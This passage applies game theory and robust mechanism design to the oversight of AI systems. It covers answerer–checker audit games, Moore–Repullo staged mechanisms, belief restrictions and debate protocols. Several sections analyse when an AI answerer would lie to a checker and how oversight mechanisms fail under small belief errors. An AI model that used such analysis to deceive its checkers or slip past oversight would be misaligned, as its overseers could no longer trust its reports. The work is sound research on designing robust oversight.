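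The conclusion depends on how the players learn about *θ*. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players symmetrically, and they can coordinate even though neither knows that the other has been told. For example, the mediator might send each player one message, which fails independently with probability *ε*. With the payoffs here, a player that gets its message and expects the other to attack on receiving one would earn 0.4 − *ε* on average by attacking, so they can still coordinate when up to 40% of messages fail. By contrast, *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when messages are timed more realistically and when there are more players.

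Weinstein and Yildiz also reverse the outcome by replacing −0.4 with 1.2. A player 1 that sees 1.2 attacks whatever it expects player 2 to do. The same argument then shows that every type attacks, because each thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other player will attack, which makes attacking worth at least 0.4 − 0.333 = 0.067. Two pairs of players could each have exchanged fifty messages, agree that *θ* is 0.4 and share dozens of layers of knowledge about this, yet one pair would attack and the other would not.

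### Any rationalizable action can become the only one

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that something similar happens in every finite game with more than one rationalizable action, provided that the possible payoffs are rich enough. This means that for each action of each player, some possible payoffs make that action best whatever the others do. Under this condition, for any type from a finite type space and any action that is rationalizable for it, there are types with beliefs arbitrarily close to the original type's for which this is the *only* rationalizable action.

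Here, types converge to a given type if their beliefs converge to its beliefs at each order separately, where the first order is beliefs about payoffs, the second is beliefs about others' beliefs, and so on. This is convergence in the product topology. Two types are therefore close if they nearly agree on the first *k* orders for some large *k*, however much they differ at higher orders.

The game between the answerer and the checker shows how the theorem works. In the original game, which had no audit, all four actions were rationalizable. Suppose there could also be an unusual checker that earns a bonus for every challenge and so always challenges. An answerer has to be honest if it is certain that it faces this checker. An ordinary checker lets the answer pass if it is certain that it faces that answerer. An ordinary answerer lies if it is certain that it faces that second checker.

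This last answerer correctly believes that the checker has ordinary payoffs and that the checker believes this too. Its beliefs depart from the model only at the third order, in what it thinks the checker thinks the answerer believes. Adding two more steps to the chain moves the departure to the fifth order and makes honesty the only rationalizable action. Adding another two moves it to the seventh and makes the answerer lie again. By the same pattern, an answerer lies if its beliefs first depart from the model at the 99th order and is honest if they first depart at the 101st. Even an overseer who had verified the first 98 orders of beliefs could not tell these two answerers apart.

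The general proof also attributes each action a player expects from others to a type for which that action is dominant, and moves these types further and further up the hierarchy. It first changes beliefs about payoffs slightly to break ties, so the resulting beliefs are close to the original ones rather than identical.

If a type has only one rationalizable action, small changes in belief make no difference. The 25% audit, for example, made honesty the answerer's only rationalizable action, so the checker still lets the answer pass as long as it is nearly certain that the answerer is rational and has these payoffs, whatever its higher-order beliefs.

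The theorem limits what a designer can achieve by choosing among equilibria. Weinstein and Yildiz show that a refinement, such as assuming that agents will settle on the equilibrium that is best for them or seems least risky, gives a prediction that is robust in their sense only if the prediction already holds for every rationalizable strategy. Their paper *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* extends the idea to repeated games. For any payoffs that are feasible and give each player at least what it can secure on its own, there are nearby types for which those are the only rationalizable payoffs.

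### Is this the right notion of closeness?

One objection to the product topology is that it ignores differences far up the hierarchy, which are the ones that changed behaviour in the two examples. An alternative is to require common *p*-belief, which means that everyone believes an event with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on at every order. If it is common 95%-belief that *θ* is 0.4, an equilibrium exists in which such players attack. In the e-mail game, each player assigns probability at most 1/3 to the other having seen more messages than it has, so *θ* = 0.4 never becomes common *p*-belief for any *p* above 1/3, and the players never get close to common knowledge by this standard.

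Weinstein and Yildiz regard such "strategic" topologies, under which nearby types behave similarly by definition, as a complement to the product topology they use. They defend the product topology by arguing that a researcher can observe only finitely many orders of belief, and that people have probably only partly worked out their own. They also note that the answer changes if the altered game has to resemble the original before anyone receives private information, with *θ* = 0.4 very likely from the start. A nearby game can then select "no attack" when *θ* is 0.4, but none can select "attack".

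The choice between these standards depends on how the designer got her model. If she announces a fact to all the systems at once, and each can see that the others received the announcement, she has a reason to trust the model at every order of belief. If she has only asked each system what it expects the others to do, she has evidence about only two or three orders.

Penta (2013) points out that the richness condition amounts to dropping every common knowledge assumption about payoffs, and argues that this test is unnecessarily demanding in many settings. For example, a designer who wrote the reward rule herself may be confident that no checker earns a bonus for every challenge. But a reward rule doesn't determine what a trained system will pursue, and the theorem requires only that some system could believe another might be unusual.

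### From one good equilibrium to all of them

The distinction between partial and full implementation becomes less sharp once a designer allows for small mistakes in her model. Oury and Tercieux (2012), in *Continuous Implementation* and its supplement, ask when a partial guarantee can hold both for the types in the designer's model and for all types close to them in the product topology. They call this continuous implementation, and it is closely tied to full implementation in rationalizable strategies. Xiong puts the general idea this way: a robust mechanism must work at each state and on a neighbourhood of it.

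For one direction, suppose a finite mechanism gives the right outcome under every rationalizable strategy in the model. Oury and Tercieux start their proof from a lemma of Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris: when a type is close enough to a type in the model, every message that is rationalizable for the nearby type is also rationalizable for the model type. The nearby type's rationalizable messages therefore lead to the right outcome too. The lemma holds because a finite mechanism has only finitely many messages to delete, and a message that is strictly worse than the alternatives remains so when beliefs change slightly.

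Conversely, suppose some rationalizable messages in the model lead to a wrong outcome. If Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem applied, there would be nearby types for which these were the only rationalizable messages. Those types would have to send them in every equilibrium, so even a partial guarantee would fail. An overseer who rewards systems for agreeing with one another runs this risk, because a remote suspicion about what the others will say could make the wrong answer a system's only rationalizable choice.

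But the theorem doesn't apply directly to mechanisms. Messages usually matter to the agents only through the outcomes they produce, so there may be no payoffs under which a given message is dominant. Applying the theorem to mechanisms therefore requires extra assumptions. Oury (2015), in *Continuous implementation with local payoff uncertainty*, assumes that the designer is also slightly unsure how the agents value the outcomes, and then fully characterizes what finite mechanisms can achieve. de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2021), in *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design*, consider the version in which the agents' best replies in the designer's model are strict, and show that it requires a monotonicity condition that is stronger than Maskin's under complete information. A partial guarantee that survives small mistakes is thus subject to the restrictions that the previous section derived for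 full guarantees.

These restrictions largely disappear if agents reason only a few steps ahead. In the level-*k* model that de Clippel and colleagues use, a level-1 agent replies to honest reports, a level-2 agent replies to a level-1 agent, and so on up to some maximum level. They prove that if a designer can implement a continuous social choice function for all levels up to that maximum, she can also implement it in a way that survives small mistakes in her model. The function need only satisfy a mild strengthening of the usual incentive condition that honesty is a best reply to honesty. They conclude that the demanding conditions come from assuming equilibrium, not from requiring robustness to small mistakes. The size of the maximum does not matter, and they say that starting from honest reports is not crucial.

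### Moore and Repullo's mechanism

The results so far concern agents that choose once, at the same time. Many oversight protocols instead have stages, in which one system answers, another may object, and an objection triggers a further test. John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that, with complete information, a designer can use stages to achieve nearly any goal, including goals that violate Maskin monotonicity, if the agents reason backwards from the last stage. Their solution concept is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each agent's strategy to be a best reply from every point in the game onwards, even points the agents do not expect to reach.

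In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) explain the mechanism with an example from Oliver Hart and Moore. A buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, but a court cannot tell. The goal is for the buyer to pay exactly what the good is worth. This goal is not Maskin monotonic. If the good is worth 14 and both claim it is worth 10, the buyer likes the resulting trade even more than if the claim were true, and the seller's preferences are the same in both cases. The mechanism works as follows.

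1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". After "high", it pays 14 and the game ends.
2. After "low", the seller can accept a price of 10, which also ends the game, or challenge.
3. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If it buys, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If it refuses, the seller pays a fine of 9 as well, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

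The buyer's response to the last-stage offer reveals what the good is worth. A buyer that values it at 14 buys, gaining 8 rather than the 7 it would get by refusing, while a buyer that values it at 10 refuses, gaining 5 rather than 4. The seller can therefore expect 15 from challenging a lie and 10 from not challenging it. Challenging a true "low" would give the seller −4, counting the good at its full value if the seller keeps it. Lying about a high-value good would leave the buyer with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, so it tells the truth and gets 0.

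### What a little noise does

Aghion and colleagues then let each party receive a signal of the good's value that is almost always right. In their first example, the buyer's signal is much more accurate than the seller's. If both values are equally likely and the noise parameter is 0.01, the seller's signal is wrong about once in 100 cases and the buyer's once in 10,000.

If the buyer always reported its signal honestly, a seller with a high signal that heard "low" would conclude that its own signal was wrong. With these numbers, it would be 99.5% sure that the good is worth only 10. It would expect the buyer to refuse the offer at the last stage, so it wouldn't challenge. A buyer with a high signal can foresee this and gain 4 by announcing "low", so honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium. Randomizing can't bring the mechanism close to its intended equilibrium either, because no sequence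 of equilibria makes both the buyer's lies and the seller's mistaken responses vanishingly rare as the noise shrinks to zero.

In a second example, the two signals again almost always agree, but a low signal is more likely to be right when they differ. In one equilibrium, the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. The buyer would take an unexpected challenge as evidence that the seller had a low signal, conclude that the good was worth 10, and refuse to buy. The seller expects this and prefers a certain 10 to a fine. The buyer therefore pays 10 even when the good is worth 14, however small the noise.

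This fragility extends beyond the example. Under some kinds of small noise, Moore and Repullo's mechanisms have a truthful equilibrium without randomization only if honesty was already a dominant strategy for the goal. If a finite multi-stage mechanism achieves a goal that is not Maskin monotonic, some arbitrarily small noise gives it an equilibrium with a wrong outcome.

The objection about distant orders of belief does not apply here. As Aghion and colleagues note, the true state remains common *p*-belief with *p* close to 1, so the agents are close to common knowledge even by the stricter standard. The damage arises because an agent learns from what others do, so a possibility that was negligible at the start can become the best explanation of a surprising move. A weak AI checker that reads a stronger system's answer before judging it could be in the seller's position. The more it trusts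 the stronger system, the more readily it will attribute a disagreement to its own mistake.

Even without noise, the mechanism requires more than rationality and initial common belief in rationality. If the seller hears "low" about a good that both know is worth 14, it may conclude that the buyer is irrational and might refuse the offer out of spite. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, studies a solution concept that assumes only rationality and initial common belief in it, and gives conditions under which a result like Weinstein and Yildiz's holds for that concept.

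The payoffs show how little suspicion is needed. A lying buyer that refuses the offer loses only 1 more, ending up with −2 instead of −1, but the refusal costs the seller 17. A seller that sees a 30% chance of such a refusal is better off not challenging, and a buyer that sees a 25% chance of escaping a challenge is better off lying. In theory, larger fines make the mechanism safer. If the fine were 20, the seller would challenge even with a 40% chance of refusal, and the buyer would need more than a 75% chance of escape for lying to be worthwhile.

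### How people play these mechanisms

Laboratory experiments with human subjects suggest that these suspicions matter. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr, Holden and Wilkening (2018) had buyers and sellers play a Moore–Repullo mechanism, both with perfect information about the good's value and with slight uncertainty about it. Even with perfect information, a substantial number of buyers lied because they doubted that their partners would respond rationally, and many expected a lie to earn them more money. With slight uncertainty, lies were significantly more frequent and more persistent.

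Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines led buyers to retaliate against sellers who had challenged them legitimately. This undermines the case for raising the fine, because the calculation above treated the chance of a refusal as fixed. Adding a taste for reciprocity to the theory explained the observed behaviour and helped the experimenters design a mechanism with high rates of truth-telling.

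This result may not carry over to AI systems, because they may not share the human taste for retaliation. But doubts about a partner's rationality can arise without that taste, since they require only that one system be unsure how another will respond to an accusation.

### Reporting at the same time

*Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (Chen, Holden, Kunimoto, Sun and Wilkening, 2023) offers a more general repair. In its mechanisms, the parties report simultaneously, and a second stage follows if necessary. With complete information, these mechanisms fully implement any social choice function for players that are rational and commonly believe this at the start. The guarantee also holds under small amounts of incomplete information. In the experiments, such a mechanism performed well at inducing truth-telling both with and without complete information, and it could also induce the parties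 to invest efficiently before trading.

A simplified variant of the buyer and seller game (an illustration, not the published mechanism) shows why the timing helps. The buyer and seller report the value at the same time. If their reports agree, they trade at the reported value. If not, the buyer pays a fine of 10 and gets the same offer as before, to buy the good for 6 or toss a coin for it. The seller then receives 10 if the buyer's choice supports the seller's report and pays 10 otherwise. Each cell lists the buyer's payoff first.

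| | Seller reports high | Seller reports low |
|---|---|---|
| **Worth 14, buyer reports high** | 0, 14 | −2, −4 |
| **Worth 14, buyer reports low** | −2, 16 | 4, 10 |
| **Worth 10, buyer reports high** | −4, 14 | −5, 15 |
| **Worth 10, buyer reports low** | −5, −5 | 0, 10 |

The table assumes that the buyer makes the better choice at the last stage, which depends only on what the good is worth to it. The seller then does strictly better by reporting the truth, whatever the buyer reports. The buyer can therefore count on the seller to be honest, and loses money if it lies. In the original mechanism, the seller had to make sense of a surprising announcement before acting. In this one, the seller commits itself beforehand, and its report has consequences even when the buyer is honest.

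With the noise from the first example, the same steps remove every lie. A seller with a high signal knows that the buyer almost certainly has one too, and has heard nothing that could change that belief. An overseer could copy this feature by having a checker record its own assessment before seeing the answer.

However, this variant still requires the buyer to trust its own signal at the last stage. With the signals from the second example, a seller that knew the good was probably worth 14 could report "low". An honest buyer might take the report as evidence that the good was worth only 10 and refuse the offer, and the seller would then collect the reward even though it had lied.

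## How much must the overseer know about beliefs?

In the public-good game with three agents and *γ* = 0.6, a designer who knows nothing about the agents' beliefs cannot guarantee the right outcome, and one who assumes an exact model of those beliefs may lose her guarantee if the model is slightly wrong. Most overseers have partial knowledge. For example, they might know roughly what one system expects another to find, but not what it thinks the other system expects. Economists have studied how much this kind of knowledge helps in markets and other human institutions. The applications to AI systems and the calculations for *γ* = 0.6 in this section are illustrations, not published results.

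### A list of allowed beliefs

In 2003, Battigalli and Siniscalchi built belief restrictions into the deletion procedure. For each agent, the designer lists the allowed probability distributions over the other agents' payoff types. The deletion then runs as before, except that a belief is allowed only if its distribution over those payoff types is on the list. Economists call the result Δ-rationalizability, where Δ stands for the restriction.

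If the list contains every distribution, this is belief-free rationalizability. If it contains only one distribution for each type, the designer knows exactly what each type believes about the others' payoff types. The list is common knowledge, but agents may believe anything about which of the allowed beliefs the others hold.

A restriction on beliefs can make behaviour more predictable without making it better. In the game between the answerer and the checker, the 25% audit did not determine whether a high-gain answerer would lie. Now suppose everyone knows that the checker thinks there is a less than 20% chance that the answerer is high-gain. Low-gain answerers never lie, so the checker expects fewer than 20% of answers to be lies, and challenging is not worthwhile. A high-gain answerer can work this out, so it lies every time.

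### How few beliefs must the designer exclude?

Bergemann and Morris found that unknown beliefs severely restrict a designer even if she accepts a small chance of the wrong outcome. *Robust Virtual Implementation* (Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano, 2013) shows that this conclusion depends on a very small set of beliefs.

In their example, three agents compete for an object, and each has a signal of 0 or 1. An agent values the object at its own signal plus *γ* times the sum of the others'. The designer can learn what an agent expects the object to be worth by occasionally offering it to the agent at various prices. This reveals the agent's signal unless an optimistic agent with a low signal and a pessimistic one with a high signal expect exactly the same value. Suppose each agent thinks that the others' signals are independent and have the same probability of being low. Then the two expected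 values are equal only if the high-signal agent's probability that another signal is low exceeds the low-signal agent's by exactly 1/(2*γ*).

For *γ* = 0.6, that gap is about 0.83. A low-signal agent that thinks each of the others has a 10% chance of a low signal values the object at 1.08, and so does a high-signal agent that puts the chance at about 93%. These beliefs resemble the ones Bergemann and Morris used to show that no mechanism works in the public-good game when *γ* = 0.6.

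Artemov and colleagues show that if there are at least three outcomes and finitely many allowed beliefs, almost every specification of payoffs and beliefs avoids such coincidences. The designer can then get as close as she likes to any goal that is incentive compatible for the allowed beliefs, provided she can make small transfers between agents. But excluding only a few rare beliefs leaves incentive compatibility as strict as the ex post condition.

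The troublesome beliefs can limit what the designer achieves even when they are rare. If every agent's list contains a matching pair of them, each agent may be certain that the others hold such beliefs, and in the example the designer can then achieve only a constant outcome. But if even one agent's list has no matching pair, the designer can identify that agent's signal and use the agent's report to distinguish the others' types.

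No survey of AI systems could confirm that their probabilities never differ by exactly 0.83. Artemov and colleagues warn that if the allowed beliefs form intervals, separating the types may require beliefs so distinct that they practically reveal an agent's signal. But the formula also allows an easier solution, which is to require that the gap always be below 0.83. If every system puts the chance of another's low signal between 10% and 90%, low-signal systems value the object at 1.08 at most and high-signal systems at 1.12 at least, so a price of 1.10 separates them. To justify assuming this range, an overseer would have to show that the systems do not hold extreme views about one another's evidence.

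### Using a known average

In *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions*, Ollár and Penta (2017) start from payments that make honesty an ex post equilibrium, then use knowledge of the agents' beliefs to adjust those payments so that each agent's best report depends less on the others' reports. The designer needs to know only a moment of the agents' beliefs, such as each agent's expected value for another agent's signal.

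With *γ* = 0.6 and three agents, the original charge in the public-good game is

2.2 × (0.6*rᵢ* Σⱼ *rⱼ* + *rᵢ*²/2).

The term that contains the others' reports causes the trouble, because it leads each agent to offset the misreports it expects.

A 2014 draft by Ollár and Penta describes the repair in two steps. The designer first compensates each agent for the effect of the others' reports on its charge, which here means refunding the whole term. The agent's best report then no longer depends on what the others say, but it is too high. If the agent expects the others' signals to average 0.5, it overstates by 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.6. So the designer also charges a fee equal to the compensation she would expect to pay for that report if the others were honest. The new charge is

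2.2 × (0.6*rᵢ* × 1 + *rᵢ*²/2),

where 1 is the expected sum of the other two signals. The best report becomes

*rᵢ* = *θᵢ* + 0.6 × (*i*'s expectation of Σⱼ *θⱼ* − 1).

If every agent expects the others' signals to add up to 1 on average, the last term is zero, and the first round of deletion removes every lie. An agent that has a signal of 0.4 and expects both others to report 0 would have reported 1 under the original charge, but now reports 0.4. The repair works however large *γ* is. The agents do not need to believe that the others are rational, or even know what the others expect.

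The designer needs more information if an agent's expectations about others' signals depend on its own signal. For example, an AI evaluator that finds strong evidence for a claim will usually expect evaluators with overlapping evidence to have found some too. The fee must then reflect the average that an agent would expect given each signal it could receive. Ollár and Penta show that full implementation is still possible if signals are independent or affiliated, which is a form of positive dependence.

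### When the average is wrong

Suppose the designer assumes an expected signal of 0.5, but each agent expects the others' signals to average 0.6. Each agent then overstates its signal by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, unless the signal is too close to 1 to overstate by that much. The designer supplies up to 0.79 units too many. For comparison, the right amount averages 3.3 units if signals average 0.5. Honesty is no longer even an equilibrium, though it was one under the original payments.

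The limit on rationalizable misreports is proportional to the designer's error about the agents' expectations. If she knows each agent's expectation of another's signal to within 0.05, no rationalizable misreport exceeds 0.06. Even if she knows nothing about their expectations, none exceeds 0.6, whereas the original payments do not limit misreports at all.

A partial repair, which relies less on the average, is safer than the full repair when the agents are in equilibrium, but less safe when they may be wrong about one another's reports. Suppose the designer replaces only a quarter of the sum of the others' reports with its expected value. If the average is right, deletion removes every misreport, but only over many rounds, because each round shrinks the largest one by 10%. If each expectation is off by 0.05, misreports of up to 0.15 can survive, more than twice the limit under the full repair.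 But if all the agents make the same error and are in equilibrium, so that they correctly predict one another's reports, each misreports by only about 0.008.

Ollár and Penta note that a designer can estimate such averages from a mechanism's past performance. But past data show what signals agents had, not what they expected. An overseer could tell every system the historical average, but she would still have to test whether the systems used it. She also cannot base a system's fee on the expectation it reports, because the system could lower its fee by reporting a lower expectation. She would need forecasts from separate trials in which she rewards accuracy and the forecasts do not affect later fees.

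### Identical but unknown distributions

An overseer may know that systems regard one another as similar without knowing what they expect to find. In *A Network Solution to Robust Implementation*, Ollár and Penta (2023) assume only that each agent believes the others' signals have the same distribution, and that this is common knowledge. Agents need not agree on the distribution, and the designer need not know it.

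In their example, agent 1 gives the other two agents' signals weights of 0.9 and −0.5, agent 2 gives weights of 1.2 and −0.6, and agent 3 gives −0.8 and 1.6. With no restriction on beliefs, every report is rationalizable. But if each agent expects the same average signal from both others, only the sum of its two weights matters. The sums are 0.4 for agent 1, 0.6 for agent 2 and 0.8 for agent 3. The designer can then choose payments that make agent 1 respond only to agent 2's misreports, and the other two respond only to agent 1's. A misreport passed from agent 1 to agent 2 and back shrinks to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 of its size, so honest reporting is the only rationalizable strategy.

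These payments redistribute the dependence among agents but cannot reduce any agent's total. Full implementation is possible only if the two lowest totals are small enough, however many other agents there are. Concentrating each agent's dependence on one other agent eliminates lies in the fewest rounds. Ollár and Penta find that spreading it evenly is more robust to mistakes by some agents.

This assumption does not make implementation possible in the game with *γ* = 0.6. Each of the three agents has a total dependence of 1.2, and the beliefs that make implementation impossible already treat the other two agents alike. But the designer could add a fourth agent whose payoff doesn't depend on the others' signals. The first round eliminates this agent's lies. The designer can make the other three respond only to its report, so the second round eliminates theirs.

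An overseer could justify the assumption by assigning evidence to the systems at random from the same pool and checking that their forecasts do not depend on which other system they are asked about. This is easier than establishing what average they expect. But the assumption may fail if one system is known to be more capable than the rest, because the others may expect it to find different things.

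### Small errors and exact honesty

A designer can allow each type of agent a set of beliefs and require honesty to be optimal under all of them, instead of assuming that an average is exactly right. *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2021) calls this robust incentive compatibility. In its leading example, each belief in the set is a mixture that gives weight 1 − *ε* to the designer's estimate and weight *ε* to any other distribution. Setting *ε* = 0 gives a standard Bayesian model, and setting *ε* = 1 requires ex post incentive compatibility.

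Lopomo and colleagues show that, in many standard settings, any *ε* above zero, however small, requires the full ex post condition. Their result assumes a continuum of types, smooth payoffs and enough overlap between the beliefs of different types. In auctions where a higher report never lowers a bidder's chance of winning, only ex post incentive compatible rules remain. Lopomo and colleagues add that Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu (2012) found that ex post implementation is generically impossible in the same *ε* example.

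Under this test, agents in the repaired public-good game misreport by at most 0.6*ε* if the designer's estimate is 0.5 for each of the others, because mixing in other beliefs moves the expected sum by at most *ε*. With *ε* = 0.01, exact honesty fails, but the largest misreport is only 0.006. If signals and reports come only in steps of 0.1, honesty remains optimal for any *ε* below about 0.08, because the true report is closer to the best report than any false one is. The sudden return of the ex post condition therefore matters less to an overseer who can tolerate small errors or use coarse reports.

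The overseer would need to measure how much a system's expectations vary when it has the same evidence, perhaps by repeating the question in different contexts. She could not determine how large *ε* should be from the average answer alone.

### When agents mispredict one another

The restrictions so far concern what agents believe about one another's payoff types. A designer might instead drop the assumption that agents correctly predict one another's actions, and use a more realistic account of how they reason. In *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, Rubbini (2023) asks whether the designer could then implement goals that violate the usual incentive condition, which requires honesty to be optimal for each agent, given its beliefs, when the others are honest.

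For goals with one right outcome in each state, the standard incentive condition, that no type gains from the outcome meant for another type, usually remains necessary. It is necessary if, for each type, the account of behaviour includes at least one solution in which that type doesn't gain by acting like another type. If every solution gives the outcome the designer wants, then that type also doesn't gain from the outcome meant for another type. Equilibrium, rationalizability and the level-*k* model of de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2019) all include such solutions, but some models of agents that overlook profitable imitations do not.

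If the designer accepts several outcomes, different types can expect different acceptable outcomes, and no single rule has to give every type the right incentives. Rubbini reports that de Clippel and colleagues used this to implement sets of outcomes that violate the usual condition.

In a level-*k* model, the starting point can matter more than the number of steps. If level-1 agents expect honest reports in the public-good game, they report honestly, and so does every higher level, for any *γ*. If they instead expect each of the others to understate by 0.1, then with *γ* = 0.6 and three agents, level 1 overstates by 0.12, level 2 understates by 0.144, and level 5 overstates by about 0.25. An overseer who relies on this model must therefore measure both how deeply AI systems reason and how they expect an unsophisticated partner to behave.

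Experiments with people suggest another restriction. In *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, Velez and Brown consider only equilibria that are limits of behaviour in which agents choose options with higher expected payoffs more often. Suppose two agents each own a house and prefer the other's, and they swap only if both ask to. Neither asking is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by asking alone. But if there is any chance the other will ask, asking has a higher expected payoff, so each agent must ask more often than not. The equilibrium without a swap is therefore not a limit of such behaviour.

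Velez and Brown assume private values and a common prior. They show that asking agents for their types works under every such prior if and only if honesty is a dominant strategy and the goal is non-bossy. A goal is non-bossy if no agent can change the outcome without changing its own payoff. The second-price auction is bossy, because a losing bidder can lower the price the winner pays without changing its own payoff. If two bidders know that their values are 3 and 2, the lower bidder may choose at random between bids of 1 and 2, so the average price is 1.5 instead of 2. An AI evaluator would cause the same problem if its report could change a verdict in which it had no stake.

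This restriction is easier to test than most. In the equilibria that Velez and Brown consider, agents choose a dominant report at least as often as they would by choosing uniformly at random. An overseer can check this without knowing the agents' beliefs. But Velez and Brown's positive results also require the systems to be close to an equilibrium, and the overseer would need further evidence to establish that.

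### Knowing preferences but not beliefs

An overseer may have better data about what AI systems want than about what they believe. Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, study a designer who can assign probabilities to only some parts of the agents' private information. She chooses the mechanism with the highest expected payoff in the worst case. A knowledge-based mechanism uses only the parts she can assign probabilities to.

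Ignoring beliefs in this way may leave the designer worse off, because a designer can sometimes offer different deals to agents with different beliefs. Zhang and Zhou find that the designer loses nothing in the worst case if, for each value of the known part, a single worst-case type captures the incentives of all the types that share it. The designer can lose if types with the same known part have different preferred deviations.

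In one application, agents vote between two alternatives, and the planner knows how their preferences are distributed but allows them any beliefs about one another. Under a regularity condition, the rules that perform best in the worst case are generalized majority rules, which make honest voting a dominant strategy. For a panel of AI systems that votes to accept or reject a claim, the overseer would have to estimate how often the systems want each verdict, but could ignore what they believe about one another. However, honest votes reveal what the systems want, so the panel may still accept a false claim if most of them want it accepted.

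### Is belief-free design too cautious?

Ollár and Penta consider the belief-free approach a useful benchmark, but think it severely limits the theory's practical value. The public-good game supports their view. The belief-free condition fails at *γ* = 0.6 because it allows for extreme beliefs, even though an overseer may have good evidence that no system holds them. An estimate of the average that is accurate to within 0.05 then limits misreports to 0.06, but the overseer gets no guarantee if she insists on one that covers all beliefs.

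The case for belief-free design is that evidence about beliefs can go out of date. A system's expectations of others may change after further training, or when it meets an unfamiliar partner. If the designer based the payments on the old expectations, honesty stops being an equilibrium, and she may not notice because she cannot tell from the reports whether they are honest. Ex post incentive compatible payments do not need updating when beliefs change.

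The overseer can sometimes avoid this choice by removing an evaluator, since two agents with *γ* = 0.6 satisfy the belief-free condition. She would lose that evaluator's evidence but would no longer need to know what the other two expect.

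## What remains of debate's guarantee when debaters disagree about the judge?

In the public-good game, an agent's best report depended on what it expected the others to report. Debate may avoid this problem because it is zero-sum. A debater may have a strategy that guarantees some chance of winning against any opponent, in which case it does not need to know what its opponent believes. The main theorems about debate give the honest side such a strategy. But they assume that the debaters know how the judge will decide, and AI systems may be unsure or disagree about that.

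### What the theorems say

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning roughly one that stays fast as questions get longer. They prove that optimal play can then settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems that may take exponentially many steps to solve directly. One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below one million and says how many lie in each half of the range. Bob chooses the half where it disputes the count, and Alice splits that half in turn. After about 20 splits, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If all of Alice's counts are correct, Alice wins whichever halves Bob chooses.

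But Alice has to be able to count the primes, and if she lies, Bob has to be able to tell which half contains the error. The theorem puts no limit on either debater's computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater to polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and has a plan for reviewing the literature. Alice carries out the plan step by step. Where a step calls for human judgement, she states how likely a human is to decide one way, such as a 75% chance of finding a clear flaw in a study. The debaters then settle the step with a random number that neither controls, and Alice moves on. Bob may object to any one of these probabilities, in which case human raters judge that step alone,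 and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

If the right answer is yes and Alice is honest, the judge accepts with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If the right answer is no and Bob is honest, the judge accepts with probability at most 2/5, whatever Alice does. Repeating the debate 101 times independently and taking the majority verdict raises a 3/5 chance of the right verdict to about 98%.

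The theorem requires that if the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most *ε*, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by at most *Kε*, for some constant *K*. The number of human judgements then depends on *K* but not on the length of the argument. However, Alice must write out the whole argument in a form that humans could check.

The prime-counting debate avoids this by examining only one branch of the argument, but such debates are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Suppose a large number is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that this is false for one of the ranges, but to show which, it would have to find a factor, which may be infeasible.

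*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task to estimating probabilities. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. If she is right about the direction of Bob's error, her reward is proportional to its size. The protocol measures the error against Bob's own later estimates and, at the end, against human judgement.

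If Alice has hidden a flaw in one of ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one statement is false without saying which, and give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a range without a factor, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next split, the error is at most 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from a flaw that neither debater can find.

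An honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any estimator, where *d* is the depth of the debate, if the prover can answer every question that comes up in its argument and the argument is *ρ*-stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. For example, the claim that most studies support a drug has *ρ* = 4 if two-thirds of them do, and a conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has *ρ* = 10. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability.

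### A payoff that no opponent can take away

Suppose the judge follows a fixed rule and Alice has an honest strategy that wins with probability at least *v* against every strategy Bob could use. If she uses it, she expects to win with probability at least *v* whatever she believes about Bob, because her estimate is an average of probabilities that are all at least *v*. This remains true if she has misjudged what Bob believes, and even if Bob is irrational.

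A maximin strategy makes this minimum as large as possible. If honesty is a maximin strategy, an honest debater is guaranteed at least its expected equilibrium payoff, which is the same in every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Ex post incentive compatibility does not protect honest agents in this way. In the auction with interdependent values, an honest bidder lost money because its rival exaggerated.

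In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side has this protection whether the answer is yes or no, but in prover-estimator debate only the prover has it. The prover has one honest strategy that works against every estimator, while the estimator's strategy depends on the prover's. The proof fixes the prover's strategy, then adjusts the estimates until that prover can hardly tell them from the truth. This keeps the prover's expected reward below its chance of answering correctly divided by *ρ*^(*d*+1), plus a small error. An estimator adapted to one prover has no such protection against another.

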